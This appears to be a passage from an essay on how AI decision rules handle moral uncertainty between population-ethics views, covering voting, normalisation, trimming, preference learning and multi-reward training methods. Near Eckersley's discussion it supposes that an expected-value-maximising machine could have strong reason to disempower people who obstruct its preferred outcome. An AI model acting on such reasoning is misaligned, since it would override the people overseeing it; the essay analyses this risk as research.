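Extinction raises the same difficulty. People can divide a budget for reducing the risk, but they can't divide humanity's survival or the launch of a superintelligence. In the earlier example, the launch had a 10% risk of catastrophe, and a credence of about 1% in the total view was enough to rule it out under expected moral value. If that credence were 10%, the delegates in Newberry and Ord's parliament would approve the launch by 90 votes to 10, unless they found a compromise such as a delay.

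Nash bargaining turns the share of the budget into a probability. If the disagreement point is each view's worst option, the person should launch with 90% probability. This would hold whether the risk of catastrophe were 1% or 50%, because the two views would still disagree and only the credences in them would matter.

If returns are linear, the Nash rule treats a 10% share and a 10% chance of everything as equally good. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who like to split their donations would be just as happy to toss a weighted coin to choose one charity for the whole sum. With extinction the difference is much greater, since a split leaves something for both sides, while a lottery may permanently leave one side with nothing.

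Repeating the lottery makes this worse. Suppose someone with 90% credence in the total view holds a new lottery each year, with a 10% chance of launching each time. After seven years, the chance that they have launched is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%, because a single draw for launching is enough. Holding one lottery for all the years would keep the overall chance at 10%, but the person would then have to stick to the result even if they later learned more about the risk.

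## Algorithms for machines that are uncertain between moral theories

A machine that applies one of these rules needs a number or a ranking for every option on every theory, and it acts on the result, even an odd one that a person can stop and reconsider. Kyle Bogosian proposed in 2017 that machines should take moral uncertainty into account, but he ran no experiments. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2021), Ecoffet and Lehman trained simple agents to act under moral uncertainty.

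### Rewards weighted by credence

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to choose the actions that bring it the most reward. The simplest way to build in moral uncertainty is to use an action's expected moral value, the credence-weighted sum of its values under each theory, as the reward. A theory that assigns large enough values can then determine the agent's choices.

Ecoffet and Lehman use a trolley problem to show how arbitrary the numbers can be. A runaway trolley is heading for X people, and the agent can switch it to a track where it will hit one person. Their utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed, while their deontological theory, which judges actions by moral rules, counts only harm the agent causes.

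| Theory | Switch | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −X |
| Deontology | −1 | 0 |
| "Boosted" deontology | −10 | 0 |

The last two rows describe the same deontological theory in different units. Yet with five people on the track, the agent should switch if its credence in utilitarianism is above 20% when it uses the first version, but only if it is above 71% when it uses the second.

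The weighted sum makes sense when theories share a scale. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore recommend using it to merge all comparable theories into one, then voting only among the theories that remain. The total view and presentism have an obvious common unit, so an agent built this way would merge them before any vote. The total view would then dominate the merged theory, as it does in Greaves and Ord's calculations.

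### Voting with a budget

Ecoffet and Lehman propose two methods for theories without a common scale. One is Nash voting, which gives every theory the same budget of votes and trains a separate neural network for each theory to spend it. At each step, the networks vote for or against the available actions, and votes used at one step are not available later. The agent multiplies each theory's votes by its credence in that theory and takes the action with the highest total.

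Multiplying a theory's values by a million doesn't give it more votes, so a theory can't control the agent's choices through large numbers alone. But the method can ignore stakes completely. When the agent faced a single trolley problem, the theory with more credence won regardless of how many people were on the track, because there was no later decision to save votes for. When the agent faced two in a row, without knowing how many people the second would involve, the networks sometimes saved votes if few people were at risk in the first.

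Another experiment had three options. The agent could push a large man in front of the trolley, switch it to a track with two people on it, or do nothing:

| Theory | Push | Switch | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Switching is a reasonable compromise when X is large, but Nash voting never chose it, apart from minor artefacts. A slight advantage in credence was enough for one theory to get its first choice. The agent occasionally compromised when the networks had been trained against opponents with varying values.

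Having several choices doesn't necessarily help a minority view. Suppose an agent chooses between Keep and Protect, and then between Keep and Settle. If its credence in the total view is below one third, the presentist network can win both by spending half its budget on each, because half of its weighted votes outnumber all of the total view's.

### Normalising over the training environment

The second method, variance voting, normalises the theories by variance before weighting them by credence. Ecoffet and Lehman average the variance over all the situations the agent encounters, so the normalisation is broad. The distribution of situations in the training environment replaces a prior over situations, which nobody can state.

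As with other broad methods, the stakes can still affect the choice. In the experiments, the agent switched the trolley at lower credences in utilitarianism as X increased. In the three-option problem, it chose the compromise when the credences were fairly close, and did so more often when more people were at risk.

However, the exchange rate now depends on what else is in the training environment. Ecoffet and Lehman drew X at random from between 1 and 10. In a simplified version of the two-option problem, with one choice between two outcomes and the variance averaged over that range, switching to save ten people requires 37% credence in utilitarianism. If the range had run from 1 to 1,000, switching to save the same ten would require about 98%.

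The choice of training scenarios could matter a great deal for population ethics. Including a few with billions of future lives would weaken the total view in every smaller choice, but without them that view would dominate the first time the agent faced a choice on that scale after deployment.

Variance voting also had the same problem as in the earlier example, where adding the bad option Neglect changed how Keep and Protect compared. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" option worth −300 on utilitarianism and −10 on deontology. Neither theory would choose it, but it increased the spread of the utilitarian values much more than that of the deontological ones, and in many cases the agent stopped switching the trolley. In the simplified version, the credence in utilitarianism needed for the agent to save ten people rises from 37% to 78%. Adding the option did not affect Nash voting.

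These results come from tiny grid worlds with one training run for each version, and Nash voting was often unstable. The results are more useful as illustrations of how the methods work than as evidence of how reliable an agent using them would be.

### Combining the outputs of language models

Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023), in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, applied a similar method to short descriptions of actions. They trained three copies of a language model on examples of utilitarian, deontological and virtue-based judgements. Their procedure for combining theories has four steps:

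1. Merge theories whose values are comparable, weighting them by credence.
2. If a theory only ranks actions, score each action by the number ranked below it minus the number ranked above it.
3. Divide each theory's scores by their standard deviation.
4. Add the scores, weighted by credence, and choose the action with the highest total.

The combined model gives the three theories equal credence because similar shares of philosophers support each. On a test of everyday moral judgements, it was right 82.3% of the time, while the separate models scored between 71.5% and 77.1%. Three doctoral students in philosophy also compared it with Delphi, a model trained directly on everyday judgements. They agreed with the combined model on 14 of 16 pairs of actions and with Delphi on 13. Neither test covered moral dilemmas, so the results are little evidence of how the combined model performs when the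 theories sharply disagree.

The third step should use a representative set of actions. Takeshita and colleagues found it hard to select such a set and used only the available options, which makes their method narrow.

The first step matters even more for the total view and presentism. Suppose a machine has equal credence in the two. If the programmer classes them as comparable, the machine merges them and chooses Settle, which scores about 5 billion units higher than Keep. If the programmer classes them as incomparable, the machine normalises them and narrowly chooses Keep, because Settle loses 2.13 standard deviations on presentism and gains 2.12 on the total view. The algorithm does not determine which classification is right.

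### Discarding extreme evaluations

In *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) try to prevent any one theory from dominating the others, without rescaling any of them. They assume that the theories already share a scale, so their methods apply directly to the total view and presentism.

In their main example, a firefighting robot has time to enter only one of two rooms. It can see a collapsed person in the right-hand room. There is a 50% chance that four people are in the left-hand one. The robot has 99% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in a deontological theory with much larger numbers:

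| Room | Utilitarianism | Deontology | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

Maximising expected value sends the robot to the right, as the theory with 1% credence recommends. The first alternative that Szabo and colleagues propose is a trimmed mean, which the robot works out separately for each action:

1. Sort the theories from the lowest evaluation of the action to the highest.
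2. Starting at the bottom, remove theories as long as their combined credence stays within a limit, such as 10%.
3. Do the same from the top.
4. Average the remaining evaluations, weighted by credence.

This removes deontology for both rooms, leaving −1 for the left and −2 for the right, so the robot goes left. The second alternative is to choose the action with the highest median evaluation, where the median is the value with no more than half the credence on either side of it. The robot goes left under this rule too.

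Szabo and colleagues call a rule fanatical at a given level of credence if, whatever the options and existing theories, someone could determine the ranking by adding theories whose total credence is no more than that level. They prove that maximising expected value is fanatical at every level, however low. The trimmed mean is fanatical only at levels above its trimming limit, and the median is not fanatical at any level below 50%. However, under the median, any theory with more than half the credence determines the ranking, regardless of the stakes.

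The published definition of the trimmed mean is flawed because it doesn't rescale the remaining credences to sum to 1. Suppose three theories with credences of 10%, 80% and 10% value one action at 9, 10 and 11, and another at 8, 9.5 and 9. With a limit of 10%, trimming leaves only the middle theory for the first action, which scores 8, and two theories for the second, which scores 8.5. The second action wins even though every theory ranks it lower. Rescaling the credences changes the scores to 10 and 9.4, so the first action correctly wins. Szabo and colleagues probably intended this, since their robot example gives −1 for the left room, not −0.99.

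### Ranking theories and adjusting credences

Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025) do not use numerical credences in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*. Instead, the people responsible for a system rank the theories, with ties allowed. For each possible outcome of a plan, the system checks whether another plan would have avoided violating a theory and was less likely to violate it. It favors plans with a low probability of this kind of regret.

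The test case is Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and must survive two hours until the next delivery. If he waits, he has a 16% chance of surviving. Taking his neighbour's insulin would raise his chance to 75%, but she would have a 25% chance of dying. A system of this kind that ranked presentism above the total view would never choose Settle, however many colonies it founded. One that ranked the total view higher would choose Settle even if the people who set the ranking were only slightly more confident in that view.

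Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, keep credences but adjust them for each action. In their example, a robot in a burning hospital, in a country under blockade, can save either a patient or a store of insulin that dozens of people may need later. The robot starts with 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in deontology. Since it can't reliably predict how long the blockade will last, it multiplies its credence in utilitarianism by 0.1 when evaluating the insulin. This gives weights of 0.06 and 0.40, or 13% and 87% after rescaling them to add up to 1. When it evaluates saving the patient, the credences stay at 60% and 40%.

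Changing the credences for one action at a time can lead the robot to choose an action that every theory ranks lower. In another of their examples, one theory values the left room at 1 and the right room at 0, and a second theory values them at 4 and 3. If the robot's credences in the two theories are 60% and 40% when it scores the left room but 13% and 87% when it scores the right, the left room scores 2.2 and the right 2.61.

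Szabo and Modgil don't regard this as a fault. They compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found within every group reverses when the groups are combined. But if both theories favour the left room, being unsure which theory is correct is no reason to go right. When a prediction is unreliable, it seems better to correct the prediction than to lower credence in the theory for one option only.

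As with a cap on value, the choice of zero point now matters. Suppose a policy would give living people 1 unit and future people 100, so both views prefer it to Keep. A machine normally gives each view 50% credence, but lowers its credence in the total view to 40% when evaluating the policy because the long-run effects are uncertain. If the machine measures gains over Keep, the policy is worth +41, so it adopts the policy. If it instead adds up the well-being of everyone who counts under each view, including 10,000 future generations under the total view, Keep is worth about 5 million and the policy about 4 million, so it rejects the policy.

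Szabo and Modgil leave fanaticism to future work, and their adjustments would do little to prevent it. A machine that started with equal credence in the total view and presentism, and measured gains relative to Keep, would still choose Settle unless the adjustment factor for the total view were below about 1 in 100 million.

### Choices that change who exists

None of the tests and worked examples described so far involves a choice that changes who will exist. The choices in the trolley, fire and missing-insulin cases affect only who survives. The utilitarian model that Takeshita and colleagues trained could hardly represent a choice that changes who will exist, because the people who labelled its training data rated only the well-being of the person described in each sentence.

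Some recent work comes closer to the subject but does not test a rule for combining views. *Story Imprinting* (2026) asks language models population-ethics questions, such as whether to act on expected value when populations and probabilities are uncertain, and classifies the opinion each answer expresses. *MoralReason* (2025) trains language models to apply a specified ethical framework to unfamiliar scenarios. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025) combines several models' ratings of how acceptable actions are.

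Suppose a machine chooses between Keep, Protect and Settle using the trimmed mean, one of the methods of Szabo and colleagues, with a limit of 10%. If it has 10% credence in the total view and 90% in presentism, it removes the total view from every evaluation. This leaves values of 0 for Keep, −1 for Protect and −100 for Settle, so it chooses Keep. At 11% credence in the total view, it removes nothing. Settle then has a value of about 1.1 billion units, far more than the other options, so the machine chooses it. The trimmed mean has the same abrupt jump here as a rule that ignores low credences.

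The highest-median method chooses Keep when credence in the total view is below 50%, and Settle otherwise. With only these two views, neither method chooses Protect.

A third view can change this. Suppose the machine has 40% credence in the total view, 40% in presentism and 20% in a critical-level view that sets the level at 60% of present well-being:

| Option | Total view | Presentism | Critical-level view | Expected value | Median |
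|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Protect | +99 | −1 | +39 | +47 | +39 |
| Settle | +10 billion | −100 | −2 billion | +3.6 billion | −100 |

The trimmed mean removes nothing, because every view has more than 10% credence, so it chooses Settle. The highest median chooses Protect. This matches the majority of credence, since views with 60% of the credence favour Protect over Keep and views with 60% oppose Settle. Having a thousand times as many colonies would not change the median.

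### Objectives that stay uncertain

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, uses population ethics to argue against giving a single, certain objective to high-stakes AI systems, such as those that allocate medical resources or control weapons. A machine that maximises such an objective ranks all outcomes completely, so by one of Arrhenius's impossibility theorems, its designers have in effect accepted at least one unattractive implication, such as the Repugnant Conclusion. Eckersley thinks this would be irresponsible while people disagree so much about which implication to accept.

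Eckersley argues that designers should build uncertainty into the objective instead of setting a fixed exchange rate between total and average well-being. With a fixed rate, the average would hardly matter in a large enough population.

One option for a machine that is uncertain between moral theories is to leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. The impossibility proofs construct a cycle of outcomes in which each seems at least as good as the one before. Eckersley proves that at least two comparisons in the cycle must be left unranked, because if only one were, the others would imply a ranking for it.

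A machine can also give each comparison a probability. Any consistent ranking must violate at least one of the n intuitions that make up a cycle, so the probabilities of violating each intuition must add up to at least 1. At least one of those probabilities is then 1/n or higher, which is 25% for a cycle of four.

However, uncertainty about the objective alone doesn't stop the total view from dominating. A machine that maximises expected moral value ranks every pair of outcomes, even if it is very unsure which view is correct. If it divides its credence between the total view and presentism, it ranks outcomes by N + p × F, where N is the welfare of present people, F is the welfare of future people, and p is its credence in the total view. Arrhenius's theorem applies to this ranking too, and one result is the Effective Repugnant Conclusion.

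How the machine handles its uncertainty therefore matters more than whether it is uncertain. Under one rule Eckersley suggests, the machine takes the action most likely to be best if that probability exceeds the next action's by some margin, and otherwise asks for human supervision. With a margin of 20 percentage points, it would choose Keep if its credence in the total view were below 40%, choose Settle if it were above 60%, and ask in between. The stakes wouldn't affect its choice, and it would never choose Protect, because Protect isn't the best option on either view.

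Eckersley lists several ways the machine could respond when it can't rank outcomes, including doing nothing, choosing at random and doing more research. In this example, doing nothing amounts to choosing Keep, as presentism recommends, so it isn't neutral.

Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents whose open-ended objectives are certain will almost always try to disempower others. He expects agents with uncertain objectives to try this only against those who probably threaten a wide range of objectives. He offers no proof, and a machine that maximises expected moral value may be a counterexample to the second claim. Such a machine would value Settle at about a billion units even with only 10% credence in the total view, so it could have a strong reason to disempower anyone who stood in the way.

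## What an AI can learn about the comparison from human choices

The agents in the previous section took their theories and credences from their designers. A system could instead try to infer from people's behaviour which view to act on. Szabo and Modgil describe one such plan, in which designers collect people's choices in simulated dilemmas, use inverse reinforcement learning to infer the values that would explain each person's choices, and then combine the results.

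Consider a learner that starts with 50% credence in the total view and 50% in presentism, and updates on every choice it observes. By Bayes' rule,

new odds of the total view = old odds × (chance of the choice if the total view is right) / (chance of the choice if presentism is right)

The "right" view could mean the true one or the one people would accept after thinking it through. The model works the same way on either reading, as long as people's choices tend to reflect whichever view is right. The learner is imaginary, and the calculations only illustrate how such evidence would work.

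### Choices that leave the population unchanged

Suppose the learner sees a doctor give a scarce drug to the patient who will benefit most. The choice affects only people who are already alive, so the total view and presentism assign the same values to the options and make the doctor's choice equally likely. The fraction in the formula is therefore 1, and after a million such choices the learner's credence in the total view is still 50%. The total view and necessitarianism agree even more widely, on every choice that doesn't affect who will ever live.

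These choices gave the views a natural exchange rate because the views agree about them. For the same reason, the choices can't show which view is right. A learner that saw only these choices and used an exchange rate of 1 would choose Settle, because its starting credence is far above the threshold.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) studies this kind of problem in general. A reward function assigns a number to each thing that can happen, and the paper groups together all the reward functions that would produce the same data. No amount of data of the same kind can separate the members of a group. This is harmless if they all lead to the same actions when the system is in use, but here one leads to Keep and the other to Settle. Skalse and colleagues add that if a system's new environment is very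 different from the one it learned in, what it has learned will depend mostly on its algorithm's built-in leanings, which for this learner means the 50% it started with.

Smaller changes, such as a change in an action's odds, can also cause problems. Suppose an action has an even chance of bringing a new happy person into existence, and people's behaviour shows only that the action is worth 5 on average. Creating the person could be worth 10 and not creating them 0, or the reverse. If the action later has a 90% chance of creating the person, it is worth 9 on the first interpretation and 1 on the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that after changes like this, the learned value of an action could be anything. The result applies when the data show only how people choose between actions. Asking people to compare the outcomes directly would remove this particular ambiguity.

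### Choices about population size

The learner can update its credences only from choices on which the views disagree. Suppose people give the right view's answer to such choices 80% of the time. Each choice that fits presentism is then four times as likely if presentism is right as if the total view is right, and each choice that fits the total view counts equally against presentism. After n more choices for presentism than for the total view, the odds of the total view are 1 to 4ⁿ.

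Four net choices bring credence in the total view down to 1 in 257, or 0.39%. This is below the 1% threshold for Protect, so the learner prefers Keep. Fourteen bring it down to about 1 in 268 million, below the threshold of 1 in 100 million for Settle. If people split 80 to 20, it takes about seven choices on average to pass the first threshold and about 23 to pass the second. A couple of dozen answers would therefore be enough to stop the learner from following a view that dominates at almost any credence.

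The learner becomes confident suspiciously fast because the calculation treats every answer as separate evidence about which view is right. If 100 people split 55 to 45 in favor of presentism, the margin of ten answers makes the learner more than a million to one confident in presentism, even though it would not expect such a split under either view.

The plan Szabo and Modgil describe would not behave this way, because they treat a credence as a proxy for the share of people who support a theory. If 20% of people support the total view, its credence is 20% whether the designers ask a hundred people or a million. More data can reduce uncertainty about which view is right, but it can't remove disagreement between people. At a credence of 20%, both Protect and Settle would beat Keep.

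### What people say in surveys

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) surveyed members of the public using a thought experiment of Parfit's with three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Participants who ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, then said which step down was worse. On presentism, the first step is worse because it involves four times as many deaths of living people, whereas on the total view the second is worse, provided that humanity would recover from the 80% catastrophe and have a long and good future.

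Different groups of British participants read different versions of the question. The last column of the table gives the odds the learner would reach from each group's answers if it counted each answer as four-to-one evidence.

| Version | Second step worse (total view) | First step worse (presentism) | Learner's odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 50 | 163 | about 10⁶⁸ to 1 for presentism |
| Asked to consider long-term consequences | 97 | 96 | 4 to 1 for the total view |
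| Told that survivors' descendants would have a very long and good future | 165 | 50 | about 10⁶⁹ to 1 for the total view |

The unprompted answers are fairly close to the four-to-one split in the model, and in an American sample they were slightly more lopsided. But the learner would be almost certain of one view or the other depending on which version it saw. Some of the change in answers between versions is reasonable. Someone who believes the total view but expects the future to be short or miserable could think the first step worse, then change their answer after reading about a wonderful future. The learner can't tell such a person from a presentist unless it also knows what future they expect.

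When people judge the creation of a new person directly, their answers tend not to fit presentism. In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) asked Americans to imagine adding one person to a world of a million people whose lives were neutral. On a seven-point scale, where 4 meant no change in value, participants rated adding an extremely happy person 5.06 on average and adding an extremely unhappy person 3.08. Presentism implies a 4 in both cases, and the strict asymmetric view implies a 4 for the happy person. Caviola and colleagues also describe an earlier survey by the economist Dean Spears about a couple deciding whether to have another child. Only 15% of his participants thought that the child's prospective suffering mattered morally but its prospective happiness didn't.

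These answers count against the assumption that choices about population size favour presentism. But they don't clearly favour the total view, because adding a happy person to a neutral world also raises the average. Participants rated the addition at 5.64 when the world was empty and 4.74 when it already contained ten billion neutral people, though on the total view the improvement is the same size. The average view and the variable value views explain the difference better. A learner that could choose only between the total view and presentism would treat these answers as evidence for the total view, even though they support the average and variable value views at least as well.

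In another experiment, participants compared 1,000 extremely happy people with the same 1,000 plus another 1,000 whose lives were only mildly good. They preferred the smaller population. But when Caviola and colleagues asked them in the abstract about adding people who were happy but less so than average, they said on balance that it would be good. More than a quarter favoured the total view in the abstract and the average view in the concrete cases.

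Reinstein, who summarised two commissioned evaluations of the survey, called it a strong start but said it needs follow-up work before anyone can be reasonably confident about what people in general think. In a forum discussion, *the psychology of population ethics*, one of the survey's authors warned that most people had never considered these questions and that their answers were often inconsistent and dependent on framing.

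### Answers that would be the same either way

The learner should therefore allow for the possibility that people's answers are not evidence about which view is right. Suppose it still divides its credence equally between the two views, but gives a prior probability of 1% to the hypothesis that people would give the presentist answer 80% of the time whichever view were right, because of bias or insensitivity to large numbers.

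Presentist answers are equally likely whether presentism is right (prior 50%) or the total view is right and people are biased (prior 0.5%). However many such answers there are, the ratio between these two probabilities stays the same, so credence in the total view never falls below 0.5/50.5, or 0.99%.

| Net choices for presentism | Credence in the total view if every answer is evidence | Credence with a 1% prior for bias |
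|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.39% | 1.37% |
| 7 | 0.006% | 0.996% |
| 14 | 1 in 268 million | 0.99% |

The limit happens to be just below the threshold for Protect, so Protect still loses to Keep, but now after seven net choices instead of four. The limit is almost a million times the threshold for Settle, so no number of answers will stop the learner from choosing Settle, and the total view dominates that choice again. The evidence could stop it only if the prior for bias were below about 1 in 100 million.

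People could also be biased in favour of the total view, for instance if they simply prefer larger populations, regardless of well-being. The same reasoning would then keep credence in presentism above about 1%. This would hardly affect the choice, because a 1% credence in presentism can't outweigh a 99% credence in the total view when the total view's stakes are higher.

A prior of 1% looks low given how people respond to population size. Caviola and colleagues asked participants to choose between a happy civilisation and one ten times as large, and told them that neither would have problems with resources or overpopulation. Participants preferred 10,000 people to 1,000, but they preferred one billion to ten billion. In another experiment, participants compared 1,000 people at a happiness level of 100 with a larger population at level 50, on a scale from 1 (definitely prefer the small population)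 to 7 (definitely prefer the large one). Among people who relied on intuition, the average answer rose from 2.71 to 2.91 when the larger population increased from 100,000 to a billion. When participants named the ideal size for a civilisation in which everyone was unhappy, the median answer was 100 people rather than zero.

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) report similar evidence about extinction in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. The median American participant put the risk of extinction this century at 5%, but thought the risk would have to be 30% before reducing it should be society's highest priority. In a later experiment, some participants were first asked the same question about a risk to a city of one million people. This lowered their median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but made no significant difference to how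 they ranked extinction against issues such as healthcare and education. Training participants in expected value for 10 to 15 minutes made no significant difference to the ranking either. If people's priorities don't respond to their own beliefs about how much is at stake, an AI can't safely use those priorities to infer the stakes.

Insensitivity to numbers isn't always a mistake, though. A variable value view would justify some of it, and people can have good reasons to reject expected value. Many participants in the survey by Caviola and colleagues struggled with the arithmetic, and only 47% recognised that 4,000 people at level 60 and 6,000 people at level 40 have the same total happiness. But those who got all the check questions right showed the same preference for the smaller, happier population as everyone else.

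We can look for bias by checking whether people's answers change when they think harder. Caviola and colleagues told some participants to go with their gut reaction and others to think long and hard. Reflection moved the answers towards the total view. When the choice was between a billion people at level 50 and 1,000 people at level 100, the average answer rose from 2.91 to 3.55, which still slightly favours the smaller population. This is some reason to give the bias hypothesis more than 1%. If the learner gave it 50%, its credence in the total view could never fall below a third, and it would learn very little from the thousands of answers in these surveys.

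### Consistency and the exchange rate

So far the learner has had a fixed exchange rate of 1. It might hope to learn this from people's choices as well. According to *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), one of the most common models of behaviour in this field is Boltzmann rationality, on which people usually choose the better option but make more mistakes when the options are close in value. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) gives the version for two alternatives:

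chance of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (V(A) − V(B))))

The parameter β measures how consistently people choose what they value more. When β is 0, they choose at random, and at very high values they almost never make a mistake. If β is 1, people choose an option that is better by 1 unit about 73% of the time.

The formula depends only on the product of β and the difference in value. If one version of presentism makes living people matter 100 times as much as another does, but is paired with a β a hundredth as large, both versions predict the same 73% here and the same probabilities for every other choice, so the data fit an exchange rate of 1 and an exchange rate of 100 equally well.

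Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons reveal the scale of a reward function if the learner already knows β. All the information about scale comes from the pattern of mistakes, so perfectly consistent choices would not reveal it, even if they included choices between gambles. This is another form of Hedden's objection about units, which is that what someone would choose fixes the ratios between differences in value but not the unit.

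Researchers can usually ignore the problem, because multiplying a single reward function by 100 doesn't change which action is best. *When Your AIs Deceive You* notes that comparisons of this kind completely determine the best policy if people can observe everything that happens. The missing scale affects what a machine does only when it adds two views together.

The common assumption that β is 1 for both views can then set the exchange rate between them without anyone noticing. Suppose the learner has data on equal numbers of two kinds of choice. In the first, people accept a free benefit of 1 unit to living people 73% of the time. In the second, they can take 1 unit from living people to give future people 10, and they accept half the time. If the learner fits each view to all the data under this assumption, the best fit multiplies presentism's values by about 0.47 and the total view's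 by about 0.011. The total view needs the smaller multiplier because it implies that the second choice should be easy, yet people accept only half the time.

If the learner uses these fitted values to calculate expected moral value, one presentist unit is worth about 42 total-view units, and the threshold for Protect rises from 1% to about 30%. The learner could have fitted the data equally well by leaving both sets of values unchanged and setting β to 0.47 for presentism and 0.011 for the total view, which would have kept the exchange rate at 1.

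If the learner uses the same β for both views because β describes people rather than moral views, it would be using the frequency of people's mistakes to decide how much a living person matters. People choose less consistently when they are tired or in a hurry, which has no bearing on the value of a life.

The same problem arises if designers learn one set of values from people who accept the total view and another from people who accept presentism. Suppose both groups value a benefit to a living person equally, but the presentists answer twice as consistently. If the designers set β to 1 for everyone, the values learned from the presentists will be twice as large. The combined system will then give that benefit twice as much weight under presentism as under the total view, only because the presentists answered more consistently.

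### How training combines several rewards

Engineers face a practical version of this problem when they train language models on more than one reward. A widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model generate a group of responses to each prompt. To score each response, it adds up the response's rewards, subtracts the group's average total and divides by the standard deviation of the group's totals. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely.

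Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *GDPO* that this loses information. Suppose two responses are scored on two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. If one response earns nothing, GRPO gives the other the same score whether it earns one reward or both. Their alternative, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), standardises each reward separately within the group before adding them up, so a response that earns both rewards scores twice as high as one that earns a single reward. GDPO then rescales the combined scores over a whole batch of prompts. In tests on tool use, mathematics and coding, it consistently outperformed GRPO. Other developers have since adopted it, for a search system in *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) and for image generation and editing in *APE* (2026).

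None of this work concerns moral theories, but the methods correspond closely to those for normalising them:

| What the method standardises | Equivalent for moral views |
|---|---|
| The sum of the rewards, within each group (GRPO) | No normalisation between views: the original exchange rate stays |
| Each reward separately, within each group (GDPO) | Narrow variance normalisation |
| Each reward separately, by its average variance over all prompts | Broad variance normalisation, as in Ecoffet and Lehman's variance voting |

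GDPO's last step rescales all the rewards together, which leaves the exchange rates between them unchanged, so it doesn't make GDPO a broad method.

Suppose a developer used the total view and presentism as two equally weighted rewards, and a group contained three responses recommending Keep, Protect and Settle. The scores, before GDPO's last step, would be:

| Response | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
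| Keep | −0.58 | +0.0087 |
| Protect | −0.58 | −0.0087 |
| Settle | +1.15 | +0.00004 |

GRPO would push the model firmly towards Settle. GDPO would barely push it in any direction, though it would favour Keep very slightly. If the group contained only Keep and Settle, the two views would cancel exactly under GDPO and the model would learn nothing from the comparison.

Because GDPO is narrow, its exchange rate also depends on which responses the model generates. Adding Settle to a group that had contained only Keep and Protect would make the rate jump. The rate could change from one prompt to the next, and over training as the model's responses changed.

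Separate standardisation makes sense for the rewards that Liu and colleagues used. In one task, the reward for correct formatting runs from 0 to 1 and the reward for correct use of tools runs from −3 to 3, and there is no reason to think these numbers share a unit. But the total view and presentism do share a unit, which GDPO would discard by standardising each view separately.

GDPO also lets developers weight the rewards after standardising them, and credences are a natural choice of weights. However, a weight of 10% on the total view wouldn't guarantee it a tenth of the influence, because Liu and colleagues found that when one reward is much easier to earn than another, a model often concentrates on the easy one whatever the weights are. They had more success with a rule that gives the easier reward only if the response also reaches a set score on the harder one. If the rewards represented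 moral views, this rule would give the view with the harder reward priority up to that score, regardless of the credences in the two views.
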